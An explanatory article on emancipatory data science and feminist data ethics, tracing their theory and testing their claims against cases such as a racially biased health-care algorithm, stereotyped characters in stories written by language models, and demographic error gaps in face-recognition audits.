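# Emancipatory data science and feminist data ethics

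## What are emancipatory data science and feminist data ethics?

Emancipatory data science and feminist data ethics are two closely related approaches to collecting, analysing and using data. Scholars of race, gender and computing, most of them at American universities, named the two approaches and wrote their main texts between 2019 and 2021. Supporters ask who gains and who loses power through any data system, from a census form to a machine-learning model. They think good practice should move power towards the people who have least. People more commonly judge data systems by their accuracy or by the total good they do.

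### Two maps of Detroit

In *Data Feminism*, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein (2020) set two maps of Detroit side by side. The older is the Residential Security Map of 1939. In the chapter *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, they explain that it was made by the Detroit Board of Commerce, whose members were all white men, and the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, whose members were mostly white men. Red shading marks the neighbourhoods the makers considered risky for lending, and it covers every Black neighbourhood in the city. This was redlining, in which banks rated the risk of a home loan by the race and ethnicity of the neighbourhood instead of the applicant's creditworthiness. D'Ignazio and Klein write, citing decades of research, that refusing loans in these places made existing inequalities worse. They also write that housing discrimination was older than the map, so the overlap between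 red areas and Black neighbourhoods isn't enough to show how much of the damage the map did.

The newer map is titled *Where Commuters Run Over Black Children on the Pointes-Downtown Track*. Gwendolyn Warren, a Black community organiser, made it with young Black Detroiters and a group of white academic geographers, in a project called the Detroit Geographic Expedition and Institute. (D'Ignazio and Klein date the map to 1971; DETROITography (2013), a website about maps of the city, gives 1968.) Black dots mark the places where drivers killed children. At one corner, white drivers killed six Black children in six months. Nobody kept detailed records of these deaths, so Warren cultivated political contacts who could get the time and place of each death and the driver's identity from the police department.

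Both maps use an aerial view, a key and shading, and neither is technically unusual. They differ in who made them and why. Lenders wanted to know where to withhold money, while the residents already knew about the deaths and wanted people in authority to act.

The writer Denis Wood, whom DETROITography quotes, calls the second map "a racial child-murder map". He writes that any Detroiter would have known that the commuters were white people driving between downtown jobs and homes in the exclusive Pointes. His reading depends on that knowledge, which the dots don't contain. They also don't show whether the route was deadlier than its traffic alone would predict. Warren analysed much more than the deaths. She noted that Black factory workers left home at three or four in the morning because buses ran once an hour, and that the timing of the traffic lights kept cars from Black neighbourhoods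 off the expressway between three and five in the afternoon. She wanted the group to set up "Black planning" for the city.

### Emancipatory data science

Thema Monroe-White, a data analytics scholar then at Berry College, coined the term in 2021. The fullest definition came a year later, from Monroe-White (2022), in *Emancipating data science for Black and Indigenous students via liberatory datasets*. Data work is emancipatory when marginalised people stop being its objects and become its subjects, and when they hold the decisions about why, how, what, when and where anyone collects, analyses and communicates the data. "Subject" here has its grammatical sense, the one who acts. (In privacy law a "data subject" is nearly the reverse: the person whom the data describe.)

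A project that helps a community fails this standard unless members of the community also make the decisions. But Monroe-White also uses "emancipatory" to describe data scientists who have an "equity ethic", meaning a principled concern for social justice and for people who suffer inequities. A bank analyst with that concern could therefore count as emancipatory even if the bank gave the community no part in its decisions.

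One purpose of the approach is to reduce data harm. Monroe-White uses a 2020 definition by Redden, Brand and Terzieva, who define data harms as adverse effects of data use that injure or set back a person, an entity or society. One of her examples is police face recognition that leads officers to the wrong person. Read strictly, the definition leaves out the harm of having no data, which was Warren's problem in Detroit.

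The word "emancipatory" comes from the work of the Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright. *Emancipatory Data Science & Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2026 conference paper that extends the framework to AI, cites his "emancipatory social science" as a root. In *Compass Points*, an essay first published in 2006, Wright (2019) explains each word of the phrase. "Science" refers to the need for systematic knowledge of how the world works, "emancipatory" to the moral purpose of ending oppression and creating the conditions in which people can flourish, and "social" to his view that emancipation depends on changing the social world and not only the inner self.

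Wright gives this science three jobs: to diagnose how existing institutions cause harm, to work out alternatives, and to understand how a society could get from one to the other. The diagnosis presupposes a view of justice, and he states his own. People should have broadly equal access to the means of a flourishing life, and they should have equal power over the decisions that affect their common fate. (In a later address, *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias*, he made the statement of moral principles a task in its own right.)

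Monroe-White's definition applies the idea of equal power to data work, but it gives the decisions to marginalised communities in particular, whereas Wright wants everyone equally empowered. One could connect the two by arguing that people who now have the least say need the most added, but that is an additional claim, and it doesn't settle who should decide when a dataset covers everybody. Wright was also critical of his own side. He wrote that history is full of heroic victories over oppression that ended in new forms of domination, and he wanted to know whether any proposed alternative would keep producing the intended results once in place.

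### Feminist data ethics

The plainest statement of "feminist data ethics" is in the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, by Cifor, Garcia and colleagues (2019). Ten scholars wrote it after a workshop at the University of Michigan that August, and each of its ten points pairs a refusal with a commitment. In the fifth, they refuse "phony" ethics codes and false claims of transparency that let the makers of a system escape accountability, and they commit to a feminist data ethics that seeks equity and justice by "helping us understand and shift how power works". On this view, a company could fully follow its ethics code and still fail if the code did not change how power works.

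In *The Seven Principles of Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein recount that a mutual friend put them in touch in late 2015, when each was working on feminist data visualisation. They wrote a short paper together, came to see a chart as the output of a much longer process, and widened the project into the book *Data Feminism*. It presents a way of thinking about data that draws on direct experience, a commitment to action and intersectional feminist thought, and gives practitioners seven principles.

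In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein are uneasy with the word "ethics". They include a chart that lists ethics, bias and fairness among concepts that "secure power", because they think such terms locate the problem in individuals or technical systems. The chart contrasts these with justice, oppression and equity. They add that ethics still has a place in data science, so the book's aims fit within feminist data ethics, although its vocabulary doesn't quite.

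Much of the language they distrust is also used in responsible AI, a loose name for efforts by companies, universities and governments to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable. The critics also take part in this field. Monroe-White, for example, spoke on emancipatory data science in the School of Information Sciences' *Responsible DS + AI Speaker Series* (2022) at the University of Illinois.

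### Power, intersectionality and the matrix of domination

D'Ignazio and Klein use "power" to mean the arrangement of advantages that lets some groups set the terms on which others live. Some groups have unearned advantages because people like them designed the systems, while others are disadvantaged because the designers did not have people like them in mind. This can happen without any designer wishing them harm. Writers in this field call a group with less power "minoritised", whatever its size. According to figures Monroe-White cites, women make up 51% of the US population but 27% of its data scientists.

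Intersectionality is the claim that race, gender, class and other hierarchies combine, so people who study each one alone can miss the harm. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who named the idea, begins *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) with a lawsuit, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. The company hired no Black women before 1964. In a later recession it laid workers off by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued. The court found no sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim, recommended that the women join another race case against the company, and would not let them combine the race and sex claims.

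D'Ignazio and Klein retell this as the story of one woman who applied for a job and didn't get it. But the layoffs matter because the seniority rule, though based only on dates of hire, still carried the old exclusion forward.

Crenshaw's article also makes the stronger claim that the combined experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism, which a statistician would call an interaction. It discusses another case, *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, that involved statistical evidence. From 1976 to 1979, Black women held 0 to 2.2% of the company's first-level supervisory posts, while white men held 70.3 to 76.8%. The court would not let Moore represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to argue from figures for Black women alone. Those figures were so small that two promotions would have brought Black women up to the expected average, and the court declined to infer discrimination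 from such a small shortfall. In 1980 a federal appeals court reasoned differently from these two courts and concluded that the same civil rights law does protect Black women. The statistical problem is harder to solve than the legal one, because anyone who splits data by several categories at once ends up with small groups, in which even a severe gap may fall short of proof.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins supplies the wider theory with her "matrix of domination", the particular way in which systems such as racism, sexism and capitalism interlock in one society. Collins (2017) points out in *The Difference That Power Makes* that the American matrix differs from the Brazilian one, although both countries took part in the African slave trade. She examines these matrices with a separate tool, four domains of power, which she illustrates with efforts to suppress Black and Latino votes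 in the 2016 US presidential election.

| Domain | What it covers | Example from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public policies that organise and regulate institutions | Legal action to declare voters ineligible |
| Disciplinary | Everyday use of rules and surveillance, to uphold hierarchy or challenge it | Moving a polling place into the sheriff's office |
| Cultural | Ideas that justify inequality or criticise it | False stories of widespread voter fraud |
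| Interpersonal | What individuals experience in their own lives | White citizens patrolling polling places |

D'Ignazio and Klein include the four domains in the matrix itself and keep an older name, "hegemonic", for the cultural one. In *Data Feminism*, they treat the matrix as the root cause of unjust data systems, and in *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) credit intersectional feminist models with explaining causal mechanisms. Collins, by contrast, describes the domains framework as a heuristic that makes no causal claims. Sorting a case into the four domains can help an investigator see where to look, but separate evidence is still needed to show whether racism or sexism produced a particular result in a particular dataset.

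### Forerunners

People were doing this kind of work long before it had these names. In 1895 the journalist Ida B. Wells published *A Red Record*, which tabulated lynchings in the United States from 1892 to 1894 and their alleged causes. In 1900 the sociologist W.E.B. Du Bois and his students in Atlanta drew a map of the slave trade by hand. Monroe-White imagines a history or linguistics student today building an interactive version as a first data project. *Teaching the Past to Build Equitable AI Futures with Emancipatory Artificial Intelligence*, another conference paper from April 2026, presents Du Bois as a model of "repair" because his charts humanised Black communities. The writing on emancipatory AI contrasts such work with texts by Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, founders of modern statistics who were also eugenicists.

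Klein and D'Ignazio trace the link between feminism and AI back at least to 1998, when Alison Adam published *Artificial Knowing*. Adam used feminist epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge, to challenge the assumption that AI research at the time was universal.

### Where the two approaches differ

The approaches overlap a good deal, and the 2026 paper that extends emancipatory data science to AI cites *Data Feminism* to dispute the idea that data are neutral. But they start in different places. Monroe-White argues that researchers have written mostly about methods, tools and algorithms, and too little about who data scientists are or how they learn their craft. She therefore puts race and education first, and her programme is largely teaching. D'Ignazio and Klein begin from feminist theory and follow data through the whole process, from the choice of a question to the finished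 chart, including the work that usually goes uncredited.

The two approaches also differ on the role of people who already hold power. D'Ignazio and Klein, who introduce themselves as two straight, white women with four advanced degrees between them, aim at "co-liberation". They believe that oppressive systems harm everyone, so members of dominant groups have their own reasons to join in. Monroe-White's definition keeps the decisions with marginalised communities, whoever else helps. The Detroit project came close to satisfying both. According to DETROITography's *Map* (2014), Warren strongly opposed the geographers before she began working with them. She then led the project, and at her insistence the geographers taught free, for-credit college courses in the neighbourhood whose knowledge they were using.

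## How do data systems carry and reinforce power?

Lenders in Detroit had the power to refuse loans before anyone made a colour-coded map. Writers on emancipatory and feminist data work argue that advantages like theirs enter data systems through ordinary decisions about which question to ask, what to record and what to predict. They say the systems then strengthen those advantages, because people use the output to decide who gets money, care and attention. This argument contains several causal claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

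### Who chooses the question

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what machine-learning researchers value. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every property its writers presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96 papers, generalisation in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight did not mention any need in society, and 98 did not mention possible harm.

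Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define these values in ways that centralise power. Performance usually means the average number of correct predictions, with equal weight for every example, so a group with few examples in the data barely affects the score. Efficiency meant needing few resources in only 15% of the papers that praised it. More often it meant building something bigger with the same machines.

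The counts are fairly reliable, though pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values appeared in a given paper. Connecting the counts to power is a matter of interpretation. A paper on optimisation theory can reasonably leave out justice, and the omission doesn't show how anyone later used the method. The sample also ends in 2019, before NeurIPS began to require statements of broader impact.

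### What goes uncounted

A well-known artwork by Mimi Onuoha shows what data collectors leave out. An Adobe article on data bias describes it as a white metal filing cabinet of empty folders with labels such as "Trans people killed or injured in instances of hate crime". In *The Library of Missing Datasets*, Onuoha (2016) explains that to call something "missing" is to claim both that it does not exist and that it should. She thinks the blank spots in a society that collects so much data reveal its "hidden social biases and indifferences".

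An empty folder is sometimes evidence of power, but folders can be empty for different reasons. One is labeled "Publicly available gun trace data", which suggests that somebody holds the records and the public can't get them. Another is for Muslim communities under surveillance by the FBI or CIA, and if a list exists, the agencies have it. Deaths of trans people may go uncounted because police don't record that the victim was trans, or because the victim had told few people. Secrecy, indifference, cost and a person's wish for privacy can all leave a folder empty, and not all of them are evidence of power. Gwendolyn Warren's case in Detroit is stronger evidence than an empty folder because we know that the police had the information.

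The "should" in Onuoha's definition also needs support. Gray's *data not found* provides some by listing datasets that people looked for on public data portals and did not find. Each entry shows that somebody wanted the data, but the list omits the needs of people who never thought to search a portal.

Collecting more data doesn't always solve the problem. Onuoha (2018), in *The Library of Missing Datasets 2.0*, writes that Black people are "both over-collected and under-represented" in American datasets. Data about them is often collected, but they rarely control how. American hospitals and insurers, for instance, hold plenty of data on Black patients. In the best-documented case of a biased health algorithm, the bias came from the variable its developer chose to predict.

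### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run "care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so software scores patients to find those most in need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had rare access to a widely used one. They could see its inputs, target and scores, and what later happened to the patients, in records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

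No database records next year's medical need, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending, which insurers record for everyone. Spending seemed a reasonable substitute for need, since sicker people generally get more care and cost more. The developer used the previous year's insurance claims as inputs and left out race.

But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, but they don't measure how much each contributes. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient.

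The hospital then automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same threshold. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Two obvious checks would have missed this. The algorithm forecast costs almost equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Black patients also made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, compared with 11.9% of the sample. They were over-represented in the programme's target group but still under-served, because they were so much sicker.

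Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the size of this effect. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients made up 17.7% of the automatically identified group before the swaps and 46.5% after. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, so 46.5% is closer to a measure of the problem than a forecast of what a better product would achieve.

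A more realistic test was to train new algorithms on the hospital's own data, using the same method but different targets. The table shows who and what ended up in the top 3% of scores.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
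| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, but the algorithm trained on illness captured less of the spending. An insurer that mainly wants to find expensive patients has a reason to prefer the algorithm that captures more spending, while a patient who wants care has a reason to prefer the one trained on illness, and we can't use a statistical test to decide which purpose should come first.

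Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little. Patients in the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each score band. Enrolling the sickest people in each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The same mechanism could operate wherever people use a convenient record as a proxy for what they care about. Obermeyer and colleagues mention police data that reflect where officers look as well as where crime happens, and hiring tools that predict supervisors' ratings, including the supervisors' prejudices. They did not study either example, so both are plausible extensions of their findings.

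### Stories, names and categories

The harm a chatbot does with a short story is harder to identify than the harm of denying a sick patient a nurse. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, including Monroe-White, 2024) draws on 500,000 stories collected from five language models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) between August and November 2023. The team wrote 50 scenarios about school, work and personal relationships, each in two versions, for a total of 100 prompts. One version had no hierarchy between the characters, such as two partners on a date. The other paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling student. No prompt mentioned race, gender or sexuality. Each model answered every prompt 1,000 times.

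The researchers inferred characters' race from their first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. About 72% of voters named Maria are Latine (the paper's gender-neutral word for Hispanic or Latino), so each character named Maria counts as 0.72 of a Latine character.

They then calculated two ratios. The representation ratio divides a group's share of characters by its share of the US population, so 1 means proportional. In stories without a hierarchy, White characters had median ratios from 1.25 to 1.34, while the medians for minoritised racial groups ran from 0.22 to 0.66. The subordination ratio divides a group's share of the subordinate characters by its share of the dominant ones, so a figure above 1 means the group appears more often in the subordinate role. For White female characters in school stories, the median was 0.25. Sarah was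 a struggling student 5,939 times and a star student 10,925 times, while Maria was a struggling student 13,580 times and a star student 364 times.

Some of the ratios are enormous, but their exact size is less reliable than the direction of the results. In a 2025 summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. One more star role would have halved that ratio. Across models and settings, minoritised racial groups came out subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender, while White characters did so in 1 of 30. There were exceptions, such as Amari, a mostly Black name that PaLM 2 repeatedly gave to star students.

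The prompts may have contributed, because in the examples that Shieh and colleagues print, the word "American" describes only the dominant character, as in "an American software developer who mentors a new employee". A model could therefore write the other character as foreign, and the stories do contain an Ahmed from Cairo and a Maria who has just moved from Mexico. This can't easily explain the results for Jamal, another mostly Black name in the Florida records, which went to a struggling student 211 times and a star 40 times. The study also didn't measure how the stories affect readers, and relies on earlier psychology research for the claim that such stories hurt them.

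The available categories also limited the researchers. The Florida records have no category for Middle Eastern and North African people, who are counted in groups such as "White", and they combine Pacific Islanders with Asians. The team had to approximate both groups using the names of people on Wikipedia. Broad categories can hide large differences, so *Gender Shades*, an audit of face-analysis software, reported error rates for combinations of skin type and gender.

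Researchers have since tested later models, with mixed results. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to open a story about someone in each of 106 occupations. Women were typically between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters. In GPT-2 XL, which predates the routine use of human feedback to tune models, men were 82%. Yet in all ten models, the ranking of occupations from most male to most female matched popular stereotypes more closely than US employment figures. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and −1 when they disagree on every pair. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, tau was 0.64 for stereotypes and 0.54 for employment. For GPT-4o, the gap was much smaller, with 0.57 for stereotypes and 0.54 for employment.

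Tests outside the United States have found other distortions. In *TALES* (2025), people from India marked more than 2,900 cultural misrepresentations in 540 model-written stories, over five per story. *Insidious by Design* (2026) describes what ChatGPT, Claude and Grok wrote about characters with South African names. Given only the name of Sioux McKenna, a South African academic, ChatGPT put the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna was logged in as herself, ChatGPT wrote about a researcher in Makhanda drinking rooibos tea. So context can correct the default, at least for a user the system already has information about.

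*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a small study, tested three models on 15 pairs of sentences in standard and African American English. When asked to suggest a job for the speaker, the models more often offered "musician" or "construction worker" for the African American English version and "teacher" or "journalist" for the standard one. When asked whether the speaker was likely to get into trouble, they answered "unlikely" almost every time for both. These studies use different prompts, names and measures, so they can't show a trend from 2023 to 2026, but they suggest that the problem did not disappear with the older models.

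### Who labels the data, and for how much

Many systems learn from examples that people label by hand, sometimes for very low pay. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Kotaro Hara and colleagues, 2018) used logs of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, counting unpaid time such as searching for tasks. Only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Sama, an outsourcing company, paid Kenyan workers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs.

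These figures are good evidence of unequal bargaining power, but not that the labels are wrong or that better-paid workers would have chosen different ones. The labels depend more on who writes the instructions than on pay. Birhane and colleagues point out that influential papers typically treat labels as "ground truth", as if the right answer existed before anyone drew up the categories. A worker who thinks the categories are bad usually cannot change them.

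### Who owns the data and the computing

Companies have become much more prominent in AI research. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% in 2018 and 2019. Ties to the largest technology firms rose from 21% to 66%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology firms are also more insular and cite recent work more heavily.

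Hardware is part of the reason. One paper in Birhane's sample mentions an earlier method that took 450 graphics processors three to four days. A university group without that hardware can't repeat the work. But it is hard to show that corporate money changes what researchers value, because companies may hire people whose papers would have attracted citations anyway. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) used software to look for stated values in a much wider range of computing research, but left the link between values and funding for future work.

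Ownership more directly affects who can discover a problem. As Obermeyer and colleagues note, outsiders can usually only send inputs to a commercial algorithm and study the outputs. That can reveal a disparity but seldom explains it. They could explain the disparity they found because they could see that the algorithm predicted cost, which the patients it scored could not see.

### From unequal outcomes to structural power

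A structural diagnosis attributes an unequal result to how advantages are arranged in society, not just to someone's mistake or malice. Supporting that diagnosis requires tracing how the result came about, because the inequality alone isn't enough evidence. For example, women greatly outnumber men in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, but this doesn't show that women run the AI industry. Chen's team suspects that developers overcorrected for earlier bias, although GPT-2 XL and later models differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove it. The health algorithm is a rare case in which researchers traced the cause.

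Obermeyer and colleagues also found the bias easy to reduce. They contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model, inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This change did not require the company to withdraw its product or include patients in its decisions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) later showed that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to tell which of three labels was least biased. Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped developers would run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient".

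This is strong evidence that a data harm can be reduced without first redistributing power. The reduction came mostly from competent measurement and a willing company. Such willingness may be unusual, though, as Obermeyer and colleagues say their experience may not be typical.

Cost was a harmful label only because Black patients received less care for the same illness. With equal access, the same code would have produced far less bias. The choice of cost was common across the industry. A Society of Actuaries review of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a well-measured variable. Because the error was industry-wide and the usual tests would have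 missed it, it looks more structural than accidental.

The harm had a structural cause and a largely technical remedy. The new label would direct more help to sick Black patients, but it would narrow the $1,801 spending gap only by whatever that help added to spending on their care. It would also not meet Monroe-White's standard for emancipatory work, because patients still had no part in deciding what the algorithm should predict.

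One case can't show how common this pattern is. If biased labels were ordinary mistakes, they should harm powerful groups about as often as minoritised ones, and they should be fixed about as quickly whichever group they harm. A survey of many deployed systems could test both predictions, but it would need the kind of access that Obermeyer's team had, and the companies that own the systems decide who gets it.

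## Does a data scientist's social position affect what the data show?

The company that made the health algorithm had the records needed to find the algorithm's racial bias before Obermeyer's team did, but someone had to think of comparing how ill Black and White patients with the same score were.

Standpoint theorists try to explain why questions like that go unasked. They argue that people's social position partly affects what they can readily know, and that critical reflection from subordinate positions can reveal what people in dominant positions miss. On this point, writers on feminist data ethics draw on two essays about objectivity, though neither essayist thought that truth depends on who is looking.

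### Objectivity with a location

In *Situated Knowledges*, the historian of science Donna Haraway (1988) rejects both the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from no particular position, and relativism, which treats every viewpoint as equally good. She thinks both let people avoid taking responsibility for their own viewpoint and for what they left out.

Haraway's main comparison is between knowledge and eyesight. A dog sees few colours, and a space probe sends back signals that technicians turn into coloured pictures of Jupiter. Every eye or instrument picks up some things and misses others, but the things it picks up are still real. "Situated knowledge" is knowledge presented together with the position it comes from. For a dataset, that would mean stating who collected it, with what categories and for what purpose. Haraway still wants "enforceable, reliable accounts of things",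 and she thinks people are more likely to get them if they admit that their view is partial.

She also sees good reason to trust views "from below", because people without power have practice spotting what the powerful deny. But she warns against romanticising these views. They are not "innocent" and need the same criticism as any other, and nobody acquires one just by belonging to a group.

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) explains how bias can survive repeated experiments. When researchers with different personal values repeat the same experiment, the influence of any one person's values tends to show up. Repetition does not reveal an assumption shared by everyone qualified to repeat the experiment. Harding therefore finds the usual standard of objectivity too weak. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine themselves and their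 community as critically as they examine their subject, including how they choose problems and define concepts.

Harding advises researchers to start from the lives of marginalised people. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, men who are free to do more abstract jobs because women do the housework can see cleaning and caring as something women naturally do. A researcher who starts from the women's daily lives sees work that someone has assigned, and can ask why it was assigned to women. Harding says explicitly that marginalised lives supply the problems and the research agenda, not the solutions. The answer may lie elsewhere, perhaps with the people who make policy. Anyone can start from marginalised lives. Harding points out that Hegel analysed slavery from the slave's side without having been a slave.

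### Three claims that need different support

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists three main claims: that knowledge is socially situated, that marginalised groups are better placed to notice certain things and ask certain questions, and that research should begin with their lives. People often argue for one of these claims and then conclude that another is true.

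All inquiry has a viewpoint, which is easy to show with examples of choices that someone could have made differently, such as using spending to measure medical need. But not much follows from this, because anyone who runs the same code on the same file gets the same number, and in many projects a change of viewpoint might alter nothing important.

Whether some social positions make certain errors easier to notice is an empirical question. A good test would give people in different positions the same data and training, then count the errors each group found. Famous successes are weaker evidence because nobody keeps a list of the times when a marginalised researcher looked and missed the error, or when somebody else found it first.

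Giving marginalised viewpoints priority requires a further argument, because a social position that reveals some errors could hide others. One could argue that errors harming people with little power have received the least attention, so an extra hour of checking would find the most errors there, or that such errors are morally worse. Harding also claims that, historically, values that advance democracy have systematically produced less distorted beliefs than other values. Establishing this would require far more historical evidence than a handful of good cases.

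### What an average hid in 2018

The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of software that predicts a person's sex from a photograph. The researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified each face's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the scale into lighter and darker halves.

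| Group | Share of the test faces | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

People usually quote the result as an error of 34.7% for darker-skinned women against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These are the highest error rates for each group, and they come from different products. The 34.7% is IBM's, and IBM's error for lighter-skinned men was 0.3%, so the gap within its product was slightly wider than the one usually quoted.

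An average can hide a gap of this size. Suppose darker-skinned women are 5% of a test set and have an error rate of 34.7%, while everyone else has an error rate of 0.8%. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 34.7% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 2.5%, which would make the product look accurate. The 5% is realistic, since darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government released in 2015 and that was designed to be geographically diverse. If IBM's software had the same error rate for each group on that benchmark's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

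Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time would have helped only a little. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, both far below the rate for darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else, though only about 27 of the portraits showed lighter-skinned women, so the perfect score for them is weak evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru do not attribute the errors to skin colour alone, because it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting as a man or woman that were rare in the training data.

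Buolamwini, who is Black, has recounted elsewhere that face-detection software did not find her face until she put on a white mask. That experience gave her a reason to run a test others had not. Farinella and Dugelay had concluded in 2012 that ethnicity made no difference to this kind of software, after sorting faces into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". A US government test used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. This fits Harding's account well, because the researchers tested for ethnic differences using categories that kept them from finding any.

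Klare and colleagues had already found in 2012, by conventional biometric testing, that the face recognition American police used was less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. So routine testing can lead to such a finding, as can personal experience of a failure. The auditors' social position may explain why they ran the audit, but it doesn't make their error rates more accurate, and IBM could check those rates with the same photographs. The audit also reflects a viewpoint, because it sorts everyone into male and female, as the products did, using name, title and appearance. The auditors acknowledge that this fails to address transgender identities.

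### Official tests since then

The 2018 figures describe old products that guessed sex. Police use face recognition to guess identity, and official laboratories now test this technology for differences between groups. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two errors. A false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person, often because of bad photography, such as too little light on dark skin. A false positive links photographs of two different people. This happens even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is training data with too few people from a group.

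In 2019 NIST found that the false positive rates of face recognition algorithms often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. It now publishes each algorithm's best and worst rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, so readers can see when an algorithm with a good average does badly for one group. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that the differences had persisted in the latest round, although the leading algorithms had changed.

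Britain has published more detailed figures on facial recognition software that its police use. Police make about 25,000 searches a month of some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests of the software. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers and ran the software against a database of about 180,000 images. The software scores how alike two faces are and drops candidates below a chosen threshold.

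The testers searched for people who were not in the database, using a threshold of 0.8. The software wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people is another misleading average, because it combines 0.4% for men with 9.9% for women. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their exact rate is uncertain, but the difference was statistically significant.

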